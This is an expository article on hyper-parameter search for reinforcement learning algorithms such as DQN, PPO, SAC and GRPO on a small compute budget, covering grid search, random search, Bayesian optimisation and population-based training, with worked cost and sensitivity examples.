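# Hyper-parameter search for reinforcement learning on a small compute budget

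## What is tuned in reinforcement learning, and what a search costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games and Go, to control robots and to improve language models' answers. Before training starts, they must choose settings called hyper-parameters, such as the size of each learning step, and the result can depend heavily on these choices. Hyper-parameter search means trying several values of each setting and keeping the ones that work best. This takes a lot of computation in reinforcement learning because each trial usually means training a program from scratch on experience it must gather itself.

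The learning program is called the agent, and it acts on an environment, such as a maze, a game or a simulated robot. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the return still to come from a given state under the current policy. An action-value function makes this estimate separately for each action the agent could take next. A learning curve plots a run's score against training steps. If the curve is still climbing at the end, the experiment has measured early learning rather than final performance, which can be measured only once the curve has been flat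 for a while.

A configuration is one choice of values for all the hyper-parameters in the search, and a run is one training of an agent with one configuration. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes its randomness, including the neural network's initial weights and the chance events in the environment. The seed alone can change the result a lot. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 agents with one algorithm and one configuration on Mountain Car, a small task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. The most likely return was near −450, but some agents reached about −250. The mean was roughly −425, which was typical of neither group.

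### Four algorithms and their hyper-parameters

Most experiments in this literature use one of a few algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the action-value function and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, which suits tasks with few possible actions, such as Atari games. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly using batches of fresh experience and discourages large changes from any one batch. SAC (soft actor-critic), a common choice for simulated robots, learns a policy and a value function together from stored experience and gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers use to train language models, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so it needs no learned value function.

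All four have a learning rate, which sets the size of the change each update makes to the network's weights. Too small a rate wastes the run, and too large a rate can wreck the policy. The batch size is the number of recorded steps used in each update. The original DQN used 32, but Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) later found in *Revisiting Rainbow* that batch sizes below 64 were sub-optimal for DQN on the small tasks they tried.

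The discount factor, γ, sets how much weight later rewards get: a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its weight, and with γ = 0.9 it keeps about 0.003%. Lower values tend to make learning faster and the policy short-sighted, according to *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, a survey of automatic tuning by Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022). Researchers usually report undiscounted scores, because otherwise a change in γ would also change how the policy is scored.

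Other hyper-parameters control how much the agent explores. DQN's exploration rate is the share of steps on which the agent ignores its estimates and acts at random. PPO usually has an entropy coefficient instead, which weights a bonus for keeping the policy random, and SAC has a similar coefficient called the temperature. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues found in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) that a poor temperature could drastically degrade SAC, and they added a rule that adjusts it during training. DQN and SAC also draw their batches from a replay buffer, a store of past steps whose size limits how old those steps can be.

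PPO's clip range needs a formula. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A, the advantage, measure how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. PPO maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where ε is the clip range and "clip" cuts r off at the two limits. Take an action with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.50. With ε = 0.2 the objective rewards raising that probability to 0.60 and gives nothing for going further. A wider range allows bolder updates, at more risk.

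These are only the best-known hyper-parameters. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) counted 3 in the 1989 version of Q-learning, 16 in DQN, 24 in PPO and 25 in Rainbow, an extension of DQN, without including those that set the shape of the network. Changing just one can greatly affect the results. *SoK* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, started from a standard library's default PPO configuration and changed the learning rate, the discount factor or the clipping, one at a time. With twenty agents trained for each version, performance after 2.5 million steps differed drastically between versions.

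### Why each configuration needs its own data

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, a researcher can test every hyper-parameter setting on the same examples. Suppose the task is to predict house prices and the researcher must choose among three penalties on model complexity. The researcher fits one model with each penalty on part of the data and keeps the one with the smallest error on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this while rotating which part it holds back. Each additional candidate takes some computation but no new examples.

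Online reinforcement learning, where the agent learns while it acts, has no such dataset. Parker-Holder and colleagues write that the agent keeps regenerating its own training data, and that those data depend on the agent's current state. If a maze agent with a low exploration rate never enters the second room, its records don't show what an agent that explored more would have found there. DQN and SAC reuse old experience, but each run usually fills its own buffer. PPO can reuse less, since it needs new samples for nearly every update.

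Patterson and colleagues add a reason that I find more basic than the shortage of data.

 

Cross-validation evaluates a finished model, but a reinforcement learning researcher wants to evaluate a learning algorithm, whose quality shows only once it is learning in the environment. The closest proposed equivalent treats whole environments as data points, tuning on some and testing on the others. It had no known users when it was proposed, and it helps only researchers who have a family of similar environments.

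Offline reinforcement learning is the exception, because the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and every configuration can train on the same records. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies on 114 such datasets. This took nearly one million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor), or about six per policy, so training still takes substantial compute even when no new experience has to be gathered. Choosing between the finished policies can still require new interaction. Omi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an estimate computed from the dataset alone could often rank the policies, though it may sometimes fail. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers how to divide a limited budget of further interaction among several policies,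 pretrained with different hyper-parameters, before the researcher picks one.

### The cost of a search

For the online case the arithmetic is simple:

search budget = configurations × seeds × training steps per run × environments.

Replacing the steps per run with the hours per run gives the search time in hours. For example, testing every combination of three hyper-parameters with three values each takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 configurations. With 5 seeds each and 4 hours a run, the search needs 27 × 5 × 4 = 540 hours for one environment, or twenty-two and a half days on a machine that handles one run at a time. A second environment would double that time, and a fourth hyper-parameter with three values would triple it. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) points out that seven hyper-parameters with three values each make 2,187 combinations.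 At the same 5 seeds and 4 hours a run, testing them all would take about five years on that machine.

Published budgets vary enormously. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, compared 11 versions of the algorithm's objective on 7 simulated robot tasks, with 3 seeds each and one million steps per run. That makes 231 runs, on tasks chosen because they need little compute. The clip range of 0.2 comes from this comparison, where it scored 0.82, against 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. Adkins and colleagues ran 625 configurations of each of 7 PPO variants in 5 environments, with 200 seeds each and 3 million steps per run. This came to about 13 trillion steps but took only 4.5 GPU-years, or around half a minute per run, because the whole training loop ran on the GPU.

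When each run is slow, experiments take a lot of compute even before tuning. For Atari, Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that the evidence for Rainbow required 34,200 GPU-hours (57 games × 5 runs × 5 days), not counting any tuning. Language model runs are similarly slow today. *AdaKP* (2026) lists one main run of about 13 days on eight GPUs and 16 smaller experiments of about 7 days each.

The time per run is the first thing to reduce, since faster code doesn't weaken the evidence. In *ARLBench*, Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) rewrote DQN, PPO and SAC to run roughly three to six times faster than in a standard library. Together with a smaller, representative set of environments, this cut the compute needed to test one search method from 8,163 GPU-hours to 937. Changing the algorithm can also help. In *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, Schmidt and Schmied (2021) got close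 to the original's median score in 7.5 hours on one GPU. Small environments take even less time. The slowest of the four classic tasks that Obando-Ceron and Castro used finished in under two hours on an ordinary processor. Their overall conclusion about Rainbow matched the one from Atari, although one of its components sometimes hurt performance on the small tasks, which the Atari results had not suggested.

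Any further cuts in compute weaken the evidence. A researcher who tests fewer configurations may miss the good values, and the results will give little sign of this unless the best value tested is at the edge of the range. With fewer seeds, a configuration is more likely to win by luck, and its winning score will tend to be too high (maximisation bias). Shorter runs favour configurations that learn quickly at the start, and the ranking may change later. *AdaKP* used shorter runs, stopping its smaller experiments at 1,500 steps instead of 2,960 to meet a submission deadline. Extra compute for one of these factors does not fix a problem with another, so even a hundred seeds will not help if the search range left out the right learning rate.

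### What the search is for

How to divide the budget depends on the goal of the search. Patterson and colleagues separate three goals that papers often conflate: understanding how an algorithm responds to its hyper-parameters, estimating the best it can do, and choosing a configuration for deployment. The 540 hours above allow 135 runs, and the splits below illustrate how to divide them for each goal.

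A sensitivity study measures the whole curve of performance against a hyper-parameter, so bad values should get as many seeds as good ones. Nine learning rates with 15 seeds each would use up the 135 runs. Patterson and colleagues suggest spacing such values by powers of two, widening the range if the best one is at either end, and adding values where performance changes sharply.

To estimate best performance, a researcher needs to run the poor configurations only to rule them out. The researcher might give 27 configurations 4 seeds each, which takes 108 runs, and spend the other 27 on fresh seeds for the winner. The fresh runs give an unbiased estimate for that configuration, but they cannot show that it was really the best of the 27. A comparison of two algorithms should give each the same number of configurations. Even then, Patterson and colleagues generally prefer that researchers not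 report such best-case scores, because it is so easy to be misled by them.

Deployment is the hardest case, unless the simulated task is itself the goal. Nobody can try 27 configurations on the cooling system of a working data centre. The researcher has to choose one beforehand, such as the default values from published code or the winner in a simulator built from the system's own records, which is only as good as those records. Another option is to tune on related environments. Testing 9 configurations with 3 seeds on each of 5 simulated systems also takes 135 runs, and the configuration with the best average across the five systems is then deployed. Atari researchers have long done something similar, tuning on five games and then fixing the values for the rest. Its success depends on which five games are chosen, and Patterson and colleagues found little understanding of how to choose them.

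## Choosing which hyper-parameters to vary and which values to try

A small search can vary only a few hyper-parameters. PPO has 24, and trying three values of each would give about 280 billion configurations. The researcher therefore picks two or three to vary and fixes the rest, then writes a short list of values for each one being varied. Grid search tests every combination of those values.

### Building a small grid

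The search starts with a list of the hyper-parameters in the code, each with its current value and where that value came from. Values that someone tuned on similar tasks, in runs of similar length, are fairly safe to keep, while values copied from a different setting are candidates for the search. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, give an example of the effect of copying values in Atari research. Rainbow's usual values came from runs of 200 million game frames. A new algorithm, SiMPLe, later beat Rainbow in a test that allowed only 400,000 frames. Another group then retuned Rainbow for short runs without changing the algorithm, and the retuned version beat SiMPLe.

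Obando-Ceron and colleagues varied 12 hyper-parameters to see which need retuning. They tested two relatives of DQN on 26 Atari games, with five seeds per setting and about 108,000 runs in all. For each game, they rank a hyper-parameter's values by final score, averaging the ranks of values whose scores overlap. The THC (Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency) score is the largest change in each value's rank between games, divided by the number of values minus one, then averaged over the values. Suppose three learning rates rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 1, 3, 2 in another. Their ranks change by 0, 1 and 1, so the score is (0 + ½ + ½) / 3 = 0.33. The same calculation can compare rankings between agents or run lengths instead of games.

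A score near zero means that the old choice will probably still work. A bad value can do harm even then, since a learning rate that ruins training in every game ranks last in every game and so counts as perfectly consistent.

The learning rates to try should differ by a constant factor, as in 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, because what matters is the ratio between two rates. Even spacing over the same range would give roughly 0.0001, 0.005 and 0.01, and the last two are only a factor of two apart. For the discount factor γ, 1 − γ should be spaced this way, so 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are sensible values. Eimer and colleagues used these as PPO defaults, with 0.9 for two classic control problems, 0.99 for simulated robots and 0.999 for small mazes. A natural grid has the current value, one value below it and one above.

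After the runs, if the best value of a hyper-parameter is at one end of its range, the researcher adds the next value in that direction. This check needs some care with three values per hyper-parameter. In a 3 × 3 × 3 grid, 26 of the 27 configurations contain at least one end value, so the best configuration nearly always will too, and it helps to look at each hyper-parameter separately. For the learning rate, the researcher compares the average score of the nine configurations at each rate, then the scores of the three configurations that share the best configuration's other two values. If scores rise all the way to the same end in both comparisons, the range is probably too short.

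Omi and colleagues had the same problem on a much larger scale in their study of learning from fixed datasets. They counted how many configurations had at least one value within 5% of the end of its range. For one algorithm, BCQ, this was true of 85.4% of the best tenth of configurations and 85.2% of all configurations. Good configurations were therefore about as likely as any others to have a value near an edge, so the high share among them doesn't show that the ranges were too narrow. The largest gap between the two shares for any algorithm was 4.8 percentage points.

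Even a large grid can cover too narrow a range. Adkins and colleagues tried five values for each of four PPO hyper-parameters, including λ, which ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much PPO's advantage estimates rely on received rewards rather than the value function's predictions. They list one configuration for each of their five simulated robots, apparently the best found. For plain PPO, three of the five have λ = 0.9, the highest value in the grid. Eimer and colleagues started from defaults of 0.95 and 0.96, so the usual choice lay outside the grid's range. The configuration for Hopper, a one-legged robot, also has the grid's lowest policy learning rate and entropy coefficient.

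### Peaks between the values

An edge check cannot find a peak that falls between two values in the middle of the range. The scores below are illustrative.

| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 100 | 700 | 900 | 700 | 100 |
| Algorithm B | 100 | 100 | 200 | 900 | 200 |

A grid with values a factor of ten apart contains only the first, third and fifth columns. For algorithm B it gives 100, 200 and 200, so the researcher concludes that B is poor at any learning rate. For algorithm A it gives 100, 900 and 100. A does respectably over a tenfold range, but these results make it look as if it works at only one setting. Patterson and colleagues warn that a sharp V in a plot of performance against a hyper-parameter may be the same false impression, caused by testing too few values. They add that it is also hard to show that an algorithm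 is insensitive, because this requires testing many values across a wide range.

The risk of missing a peak can be estimated from its width and the grid spacing. Suppose performance is good over a band of hyper-parameter values whose highest is w times its lowest, and neighbouring grid values differ by a factor r. If w is at least r, a band inside the grid's range always contains a grid value. If w is smaller and the band is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale, the chance of hitting it is log w / log r. With w = 3 and r = 10, the chance is 48%. If three hyper-parameters have independent bands of this width, a grid hits all three about 11% of the time. Halving the logarithmic spacing, to a factor of about 3.2, raises the chance for a single hyper-parameter to about 95%, but covering the same range then takes five values instead of three.

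### The cost of a full grid

A grid with k values for each of d hyper-parameters has k^d configurations, so adding values quickly increases the compute needed. Seven hyper-parameters at three values each give 2,187 configurations. With three hyper-parameters, going from three values each to five increases the grid from 27 configurations to 125. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, gives the example of an ordinary-looking list of six neural-network settings with three or four options each. The full grid has 3,072 configurations, which would take 64 days on one GPU at half an hour per configuration.

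A grid of N configurations over d hyper-parameters allows about N^(1/d) values of each, so 60 configurations over six hyper-parameters allow about two values each. Both values are then at the edges of the range tried, and the results cannot show whether performance peaks between them. Scheidegger recommends grids only for up to three hyper-parameters. Random search, the subject of the next section, avoids this limit by drawing a new value of every hyper-parameter for each configuration.

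Changing one hyper-parameter at a time, while holding the others at their defaults, takes fewer runs than a grid because the numbers of values to try are added rather than multiplied. Such a sweep never tests two changes together, so it can miss a high learning rate that works only with a small clip range.

### Which hyper-parameters matter

Eimer and colleagues (2023) ran sweeps of this kind for PPO, DQN and SAC, with five seeds per value. Their environments were the control problems Acrobot and Pendulum, two small mazes from the MiniGrid collection, and three simulated robots from Brax. PPO had ten learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.01, five entropy coefficients and ten clip ranges, which makes 25 values and 125 runs per environment. A full grid of the same values would have needed 2,500 runs. (The main text mentions 11 hyper-parameters for PPO, 8 for DQN and 7 for SAC, but the appendix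 lists sweep values for only three per algorithm.)

Almost everything they varied made a difference. The worst value came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 settings, and median performance dropped by less than 20% in only 13. But these counts depend on how bad the worst value was, and the values covered a very wide range. The learning rates span a factor of 20,000, and the clip ranges include 0, at which no change to the policy can improve PPO's objective. The counts are good evidence that a carelessly chosen value can ruin a run, but weaker evidence that a researcher who starts from a reasonable default has much to gain from tuning.

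Eimer and colleagues also used fANOVA, a method that estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each hyper-parameter. One or two hyper-parameters dominated in each environment, but not always the same ones. For PPO, the dominant one was the learning rate on Acrobot, the clip range on Pendulum and λ on the mazes.

Omi and colleagues reached a similar result in 2026 with far more data. For most of their algorithms, scores depended mainly on one to three hyper-parameters, often different ones for different datasets. For ACT, which imitates demonstrations by predicting short sequences of actions, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the sequence length mattered more on several datasets. They measured importance by the rank correlation between a hyper-parameter's value and the score. This can miss a hyper-parameter whose best value is in the middle of its range, because the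 rise and fall in score cancel out.

Knowing that a hyper-parameter matters doesn't settle whether it needs retuning for every new task. Adkins and colleagues measure that directly. They score a configuration by its average return over the whole of training, then rescale the scores in each environment so that the 5th percentile of all results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. An algorithm's sensitivity is

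(average over environments of the best score there) − (best average score of any single configuration).

Suppose configuration A scores 0.9 and 0.2 in two environments, B scores 0.3 and 1.0, and C scores 0.7 and 0.8. Tuning separately for each environment gives an average score of (0.9 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.95. The best single configuration is C, with an average of 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.95 - 0.75 = 0.20.

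Their companion measure, effective hyper-parameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of hyper-parameters one must retune for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For plain PPO, the best one to retune was λ, the best pair was λ and the entropy coefficient, and the best three added the value function's learning rate. The policy's learning rate came last. The listed configurations suggest that this is because the right value barely changed between tasks, as it was 0.0001 for four of the five robots. A wrong value might still do a lot of damage.

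Changing the algorithm can change how sensitive it is to its hyper-parameters. Adkins and colleagues tested three ways of rescaling PPO's advantage estimates, a step that many people expect to make tuning easier. All three raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. These results come from one grid and five fairly similar robots. Adding easy environments where every configuration does well would lower the sensitivity. Adkins and colleagues also dropped configurations that diverged (broke down numerically) in more than 10% of runs and averaged the rest over only the runs that didn't diverge, which makes fragile configurations look somewhat better than they are.

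### How many to tune

Researchers disagree about what to do with these findings. Eimer and colleagues advise tuning as many hyper-parameters as possible with automated search, because nobody knows in advance which one will matter most in a new environment, and because they found almost no complicated interactions in the two tasks where they looked for them. They successfully tuned up to 14 hyper-parameters at once and suggest pruning only much larger sets.

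Their own comparison gives this advice less support than one might expect. With a budget of ten full runs, they tuned either the learning rate alone, three hyper-parameters, or the full set. Random search on Acrobot ended at 78, 80 and 83 respectively, where lower is better. They tried three search methods on two tasks, and in five of the six cases the learning rate alone gave the best average score or tied for it. In the sixth case, one method on Pendulum improved from 207 to 78 with the full set. Scores often varied widely between repeated searches, and all of them come from the tuning seeds. I think the table shows that tuning a larger set often does little harm under automated search, which is a weaker claim than that it helps.

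In *Position*, Tang and Zhang argue for tuning less, because the agent has to gather new experience for every configuration. They propose two measures that account for this experience. Let M be the number of configurations in the grid.

Effective sample complexity is M × T, where M is the number of configurations in the grid and T is the number of episodes the best one needs to reach a target level of performance. For a hypothetical problem, if the best configuration in a grid of 3 needs 900 episodes, the effective sample complexity is 2,700 episodes. If a grid of 27 includes a faster configuration that needs 500, the effective sample complexity is 13,500 episodes.

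Effective area under the curve divides a fixed total of episodes equally among the M configurations. It then adds up the best configuration's returns over its share and multiplies by M. A larger grid therefore leaves less time for each configuration to learn. If the total were 3 million steps, a grid of 81 would leave about 37,000 steps each, and the measure would favor configurations that learn quickly at the start.

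Tang and Zhang tested two versions of PPO on five simulated robot tasks from MuJoCo (Hopper, Ant, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Walker2d). They tried three values each for the policy's learning rate, the value function's learning rate, the entropy coefficient and λ, and ran each of the 81 configurations 10 times per task, with 3 million steps per run. For each m from 0 to 4, they chose the best set of m hyper-parameters to tune separately for each task and the best fixed values for the others, which left 3^m configurations to search per task. Both measures typically got worse as m grew, and tuning one or two well-chosen hyper-parameters could beat tuning more. λ was the best single hyper-parameter to tune for both versions and both measures, which agrees with Adkins and colleagues.

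How much of this comes from charging for a full grid? Under effective sample complexity, every additional hyper-parameter with three values triples the cost, so it pays only if the new winner learns three times as fast. That is a lot to ask. A one-at-a-time sweep needs only the default configuration and two alternatives per hyper-parameter:

| Hyper-parameters tuned | Full grid | One at a time | Speed-up needed to match tuning one: full grid | Speed-up needed: one at a time |
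|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 81 | 9 | 27 | 3 |

With four hyper-parameters, the winner of a full grid has to learn 27 times as fast as the winner of a three-value search to make up for the extra compute. After a one-at-a-time sweep, it has to learn only 3 times as fast. The required speed-up is therefore large mostly because of the grid. These figures don't prove that tuning four hyper-parameters is worthwhile, since the one-at-a-time sweep may settle on a worse configuration. Tang and Zhang justify counting the full grid's compute with a worst-case theorem about searches that know nothing about the algorithm, but real searches can often do better than the worst case.

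Another assumption has the opposite effect from the full charge, because it makes fixing hyper-parameters look as if it takes little compute. The accounting counts no runs for choosing the fixed values, although Tang and Zhang chose them using results from the whole grid on the same five robots. Their ranges were also good to begin with. For standard PPO, all four ranges run exactly from the lowest to the highest value that Adkins and colleagues list for the Brax versions of these robots, so the earlier study's 625,000 runs of plain PPO had in effect done part of the search. Someone with a new kind of task has no such list, and a bad fixed value could do more harm than varying an extra hyper-parameter would.

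The two recommendations therefore suit different kinds of search. An automated search with a fixed number of runs uses the same compute however many hyper-parameters it covers, so it can include doubtful ones. In a hand-built grid, adding a hyper-parameter with three values triples the number of runs. A grid is usually limited to two or three hyper-parameters for this reason, provided the defaults for the rest come from similar tasks and run lengths.

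### A budget of 27 configurations

Suppose a researcher wants to tune PPO for a new walking robot and has enough compute for 27 configurations with four seeds each. At four hours a run, the 108 runs would take 18 days on a machine that handles one at a time. Omi and colleagues found that most of the improvement on continuous-control datasets came within the first 25 to 50 configurations, though they used random and model-guided search. A 3 × 3 × 3 grid would use all 27 configurations at once and leave none for widening a range, so the researcher searches in stages. All the scores below are illustrative.

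The researcher lists PPO's hyper-parameters and fixes most of them, including the batch size and the network, at values published for similar robots. The researcher then varies the other five one at a time, trying one value above and one below each default. With the default configuration, that makes 11 in total.

| Hyper-parameter | Values | Lower value | Default | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
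| Learning rate | 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| λ | 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 | 2,300 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| Discount factor | 0.97, 0.99, 0.997 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 1,950 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 2,050 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Clip range | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 2,050 |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 200, an average of four runs has a standard error of 100, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 140. The effects of the entropy coefficient and the clip range are indistinguishable from noise. The discount factor clearly matters, but no tested value beat its default. The learning rate and λ are the two worth varying together.

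A 3 × 3 grid of these two hyper-parameters needs nine configurations, and the sweep has already covered five of them. The remaining four, at the corners, bring the total to 15.

| | Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 | 1,600 | 2,300 | 2,700 |
| λ = 0.95 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| λ = 0.975 | 1,200 | 1,700 | 1,900 |

The best configuration is in a corner, and scores rise towards it along both axes, so both ranges need widening. The researcher adds a learning rate of 0.003 and a λ of 0.8, but tests them only near the best configuration: the new rate with λ at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the new λ with rates of 0.0003 and 0.001. These five configurations bring the total to 20. At the higher learning rate, scores collapse to 1,000 or less. With λ at 0.8 and the rate at 0.001, the score is 2,600, about the same as before. The best configuration now has tested values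 on both sides of its learning rate and its λ.

The score drops so sharply between neighbouring learning rates, from 2,700 to 1,000, that a better rate could lie between those tested. The next two configurations therefore use rates of 0.0005 and 0.002, with λ at 0.9. They score 2,600 and 2,000, so a much better value in between is unlikely.

The researcher uses the five remaining configurations to revisit the hyper-parameters that the first sweep set aside, because their best values may have changed now that the learning rate is three times as high. The researcher tries the lower and higher values of the clip range and the entropy coefficient again, and a discount factor of 0.997. A clip range of 0.1 scores 2,850, and the other four configurations score between 2,400 and 2,700. The gain of 150 over the previous best configuration is about one standard error of the difference, and it is the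 best of five attempts, so four seeds are too few to tell whether the smaller clip range is an improvement. The researcher therefore runs both configurations on fresh seeds.

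## Random and automated search at the same cost as a grid

A 3 × 3 × 3 grid has 27 configurations but tests only three learning rates. Random search uses the same budget to run 27 configurations drawn at random from stated ranges, so it tests 27 learning rates and 27 values of every other continuous hyper-parameter in the search. More elaborate methods use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, or change the hyper-parameters while the agents train.

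### Why random points can beat a grid

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explain the advantage of random search with nine points on a square. If one side is the learning rate and the other is a hyper-parameter that barely affects the score, a 3 × 3 grid tests three learning rates three times each, and the repeats add almost no information. Nine random points test nine values of each hyper-parameter, so the researcher doesn't need to know beforehand which one matters.

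The argument works only if a few hyper-parameters account for most of the differences in score. Bergstra and Bengio checked this on image classifiers with seven hyper-parameters and found that between one and four mattered on each dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the others that did varied between datasets. Random searches of 8 configurations matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 configurations. Becktepe and colleagues later found much the same pattern in reinforcement learning. Their versions of DQN, PPO and SAC have 10 to 13 hyper-parameters, and in most environments only two to four of these had an importance of at least 5%.

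Random search, like a grid, should spread learning rates on a logarithmic scale, for example by drawing u uniformly at random between −5 and −2 and using 10^u as the learning rate.

### The chance of finding a good configuration

Let p be the fraction of the searched space that counts as good. One random configuration misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent configurations all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is good is therefore

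1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the best 5% of the space, p = 0.05:

| Configurations | Chance that at least one is in the best 5% |
|---|---|
| 9 | 37% |
| 27 | 75% |
| 60 | 95% |

These figures assume independent draws. The value of p depends on how the researcher samples configurations, so switching from a linear to a logarithmic scale changes what "5% of the space" means. Even the best 5% may perform poorly, for example if the search range leaves out every workable learning rate.

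The number of hyper-parameters can still affect the chance of finding a configuration that works, although it doesn't appear in the formula. Adding a hyper-parameter that hardly matters leaves the chance unchanged. But if three hyper-parameters all matter and each works over only a fifth of its range, only 1 configuration in 125 works, and 27 draws have about a 20% chance of including one.

With 108 runs, a researcher could test 54 configurations on two seeds each instead of 27 on four. This raises the chance of including a configuration from the best 5% from 75% to 94%, but it also makes each average noisier, so the researcher is more likely to choose a configuration that scored well by luck.

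### When a grid is still the better choice

Grids do well when every hyper-parameter matters and the good values cover a wide band. Suppose three hyper-parameters each work over a third of their range, and a grid has one value in the middle of each third. The 27 grid points always include a good configuration, while 27 random points include one 64% of the time. If instead only one hyper-parameter matters and its good band covers 5% of the range, at least one of the grid's three values falls in the band about 16% of the time, compared with 75% for the random points.

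Bergstra and Bengio found the same contrast in a simulation where targets filled 1% of a three- or five-dimensional space. Some grids were best at finding cube-shaped targets, but no grid was competitive at finding long, thin ones, which represent cases where some hyper-parameters hardly matter. A Sobol sequence, a list of points that spreads more evenly than random ones, outperformed random search by a few percentage points, mostly in searches of 100 to 300 configurations.

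With only one or two hyper-parameters, a grid is reliable and leaves smaller gaps than random search. Nine evenly spaced values are an eighth of the range apart, whereas with nine random values the largest gap averages 29% of the range. Plotting performance against one hyper-parameter also requires choosing its values rather than drawing them at random, and running several seeds at each. To see whether its effect depends on the other hyper-parameters, Bergstra and Bengio suggest drawing random values for the others and reusing the same draws at every point. For example, five learning rates, each combined with the same five random settings of the other hyper-parameters, make 25 configurations.

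Random search is also easier to manage. The researcher can stop it at any time, add configurations if more compute becomes available, or drop one after a machine crashes, and still have a complete random search.

### Bayesian optimisation

Random search ignores its own results. If the first ten configurations show that high learning rates fail, the eleventh is as likely to have one as before. Bayesian optimisation uses those results to choose the next configuration:

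1. The researcher runs a few configurations, often random ones, and records their scores.
2. The software fits a statistical model that predicts the score of any untested configuration, together with an uncertainty. The uncertainty is usually small near tested configurations and large far from them.
3. It searches the model for the configuration with the most promising combination of predicted score and uncertainty.
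4. The researcher runs that configuration, adds its score to the data and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A common measure of promise in step 3 is expected improvement, the average amount by which a configuration would beat the incumbent (the best so far), counting any shortfall as zero. If the model predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the incumbent scored b, then

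expected improvement = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − b) / σ,

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability and φ its density. As an illustration, let the incumbent score 2,000. Configuration A has a predicted score of 2,050 with a standard deviation of 20, and its expected improvement is 50. Configuration B has a lower prediction, 1,950, but a standard deviation of 200, and its expected improvement is 57. The software proposes B, because the model knows so little about it that a large gain is possible.

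Learning from earlier results helps most when good configurations are rare. Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with manual search on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network with up to 32 hyper-parameters. The random searches tried 128 configurations, while the manual searches, in which experts chose each step, tried 41 on average. Random search did worse on three of eight datasets and better on one. Bergstra and colleagues had already automated the step-by-step approach, using expected improvement, in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011). On the hardest of these problems, their method found significantly better results than any previously reported.

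The advantage shrinks on a small budget. If the first ten of 16 configurations are random, only six proposals use the model. One lucky seed can also raise the model's predictions for a whole region of the search space, and each proposal has to wait for earlier runs to finish. The *Hyperparameter Tuning* guide for RL Baselines3 Zoo, a widely used reinforcement learning toolkit, gives an example with 1,000 configurations of up to 50,000 steps each on the small Mountain Car task. Few researchers have enough compute to run that many on a slow task.

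### Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) adjusts hyper-parameters during training. Suppose eight agents start with different configurations, each with a budget of one million steps. Every 50,000 steps, the software pauses them, compares their scores, and replaces the worst agent's network and hyper-parameters with copies of the best agent's. It then perturbs the copied hyper-parameters, for example by raising or lowering the learning rate by 20%, and resumes training.

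The whole search uses as much compute as eight full runs and, with eight machines, takes about as long as one. It returns a trained agent and the hyper-parameter schedule used to train it. For example, the winner's learning rate might have started at 0.0003, risen to 0.00036, then fallen to 0.00029. Unlike a fixed configuration, a schedule can suit an algorithm that needs large updates early and small ones later.

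One drawback is that eight agents start with only eight configurations, and copying soon reduces the variety. The comparison at each pause also favours whichever agent is ahead at that moment, including one that learned fast and is about to stall. Because the schedule developed alongside particular networks, it may not work when the researcher replays it on a fresh seed.

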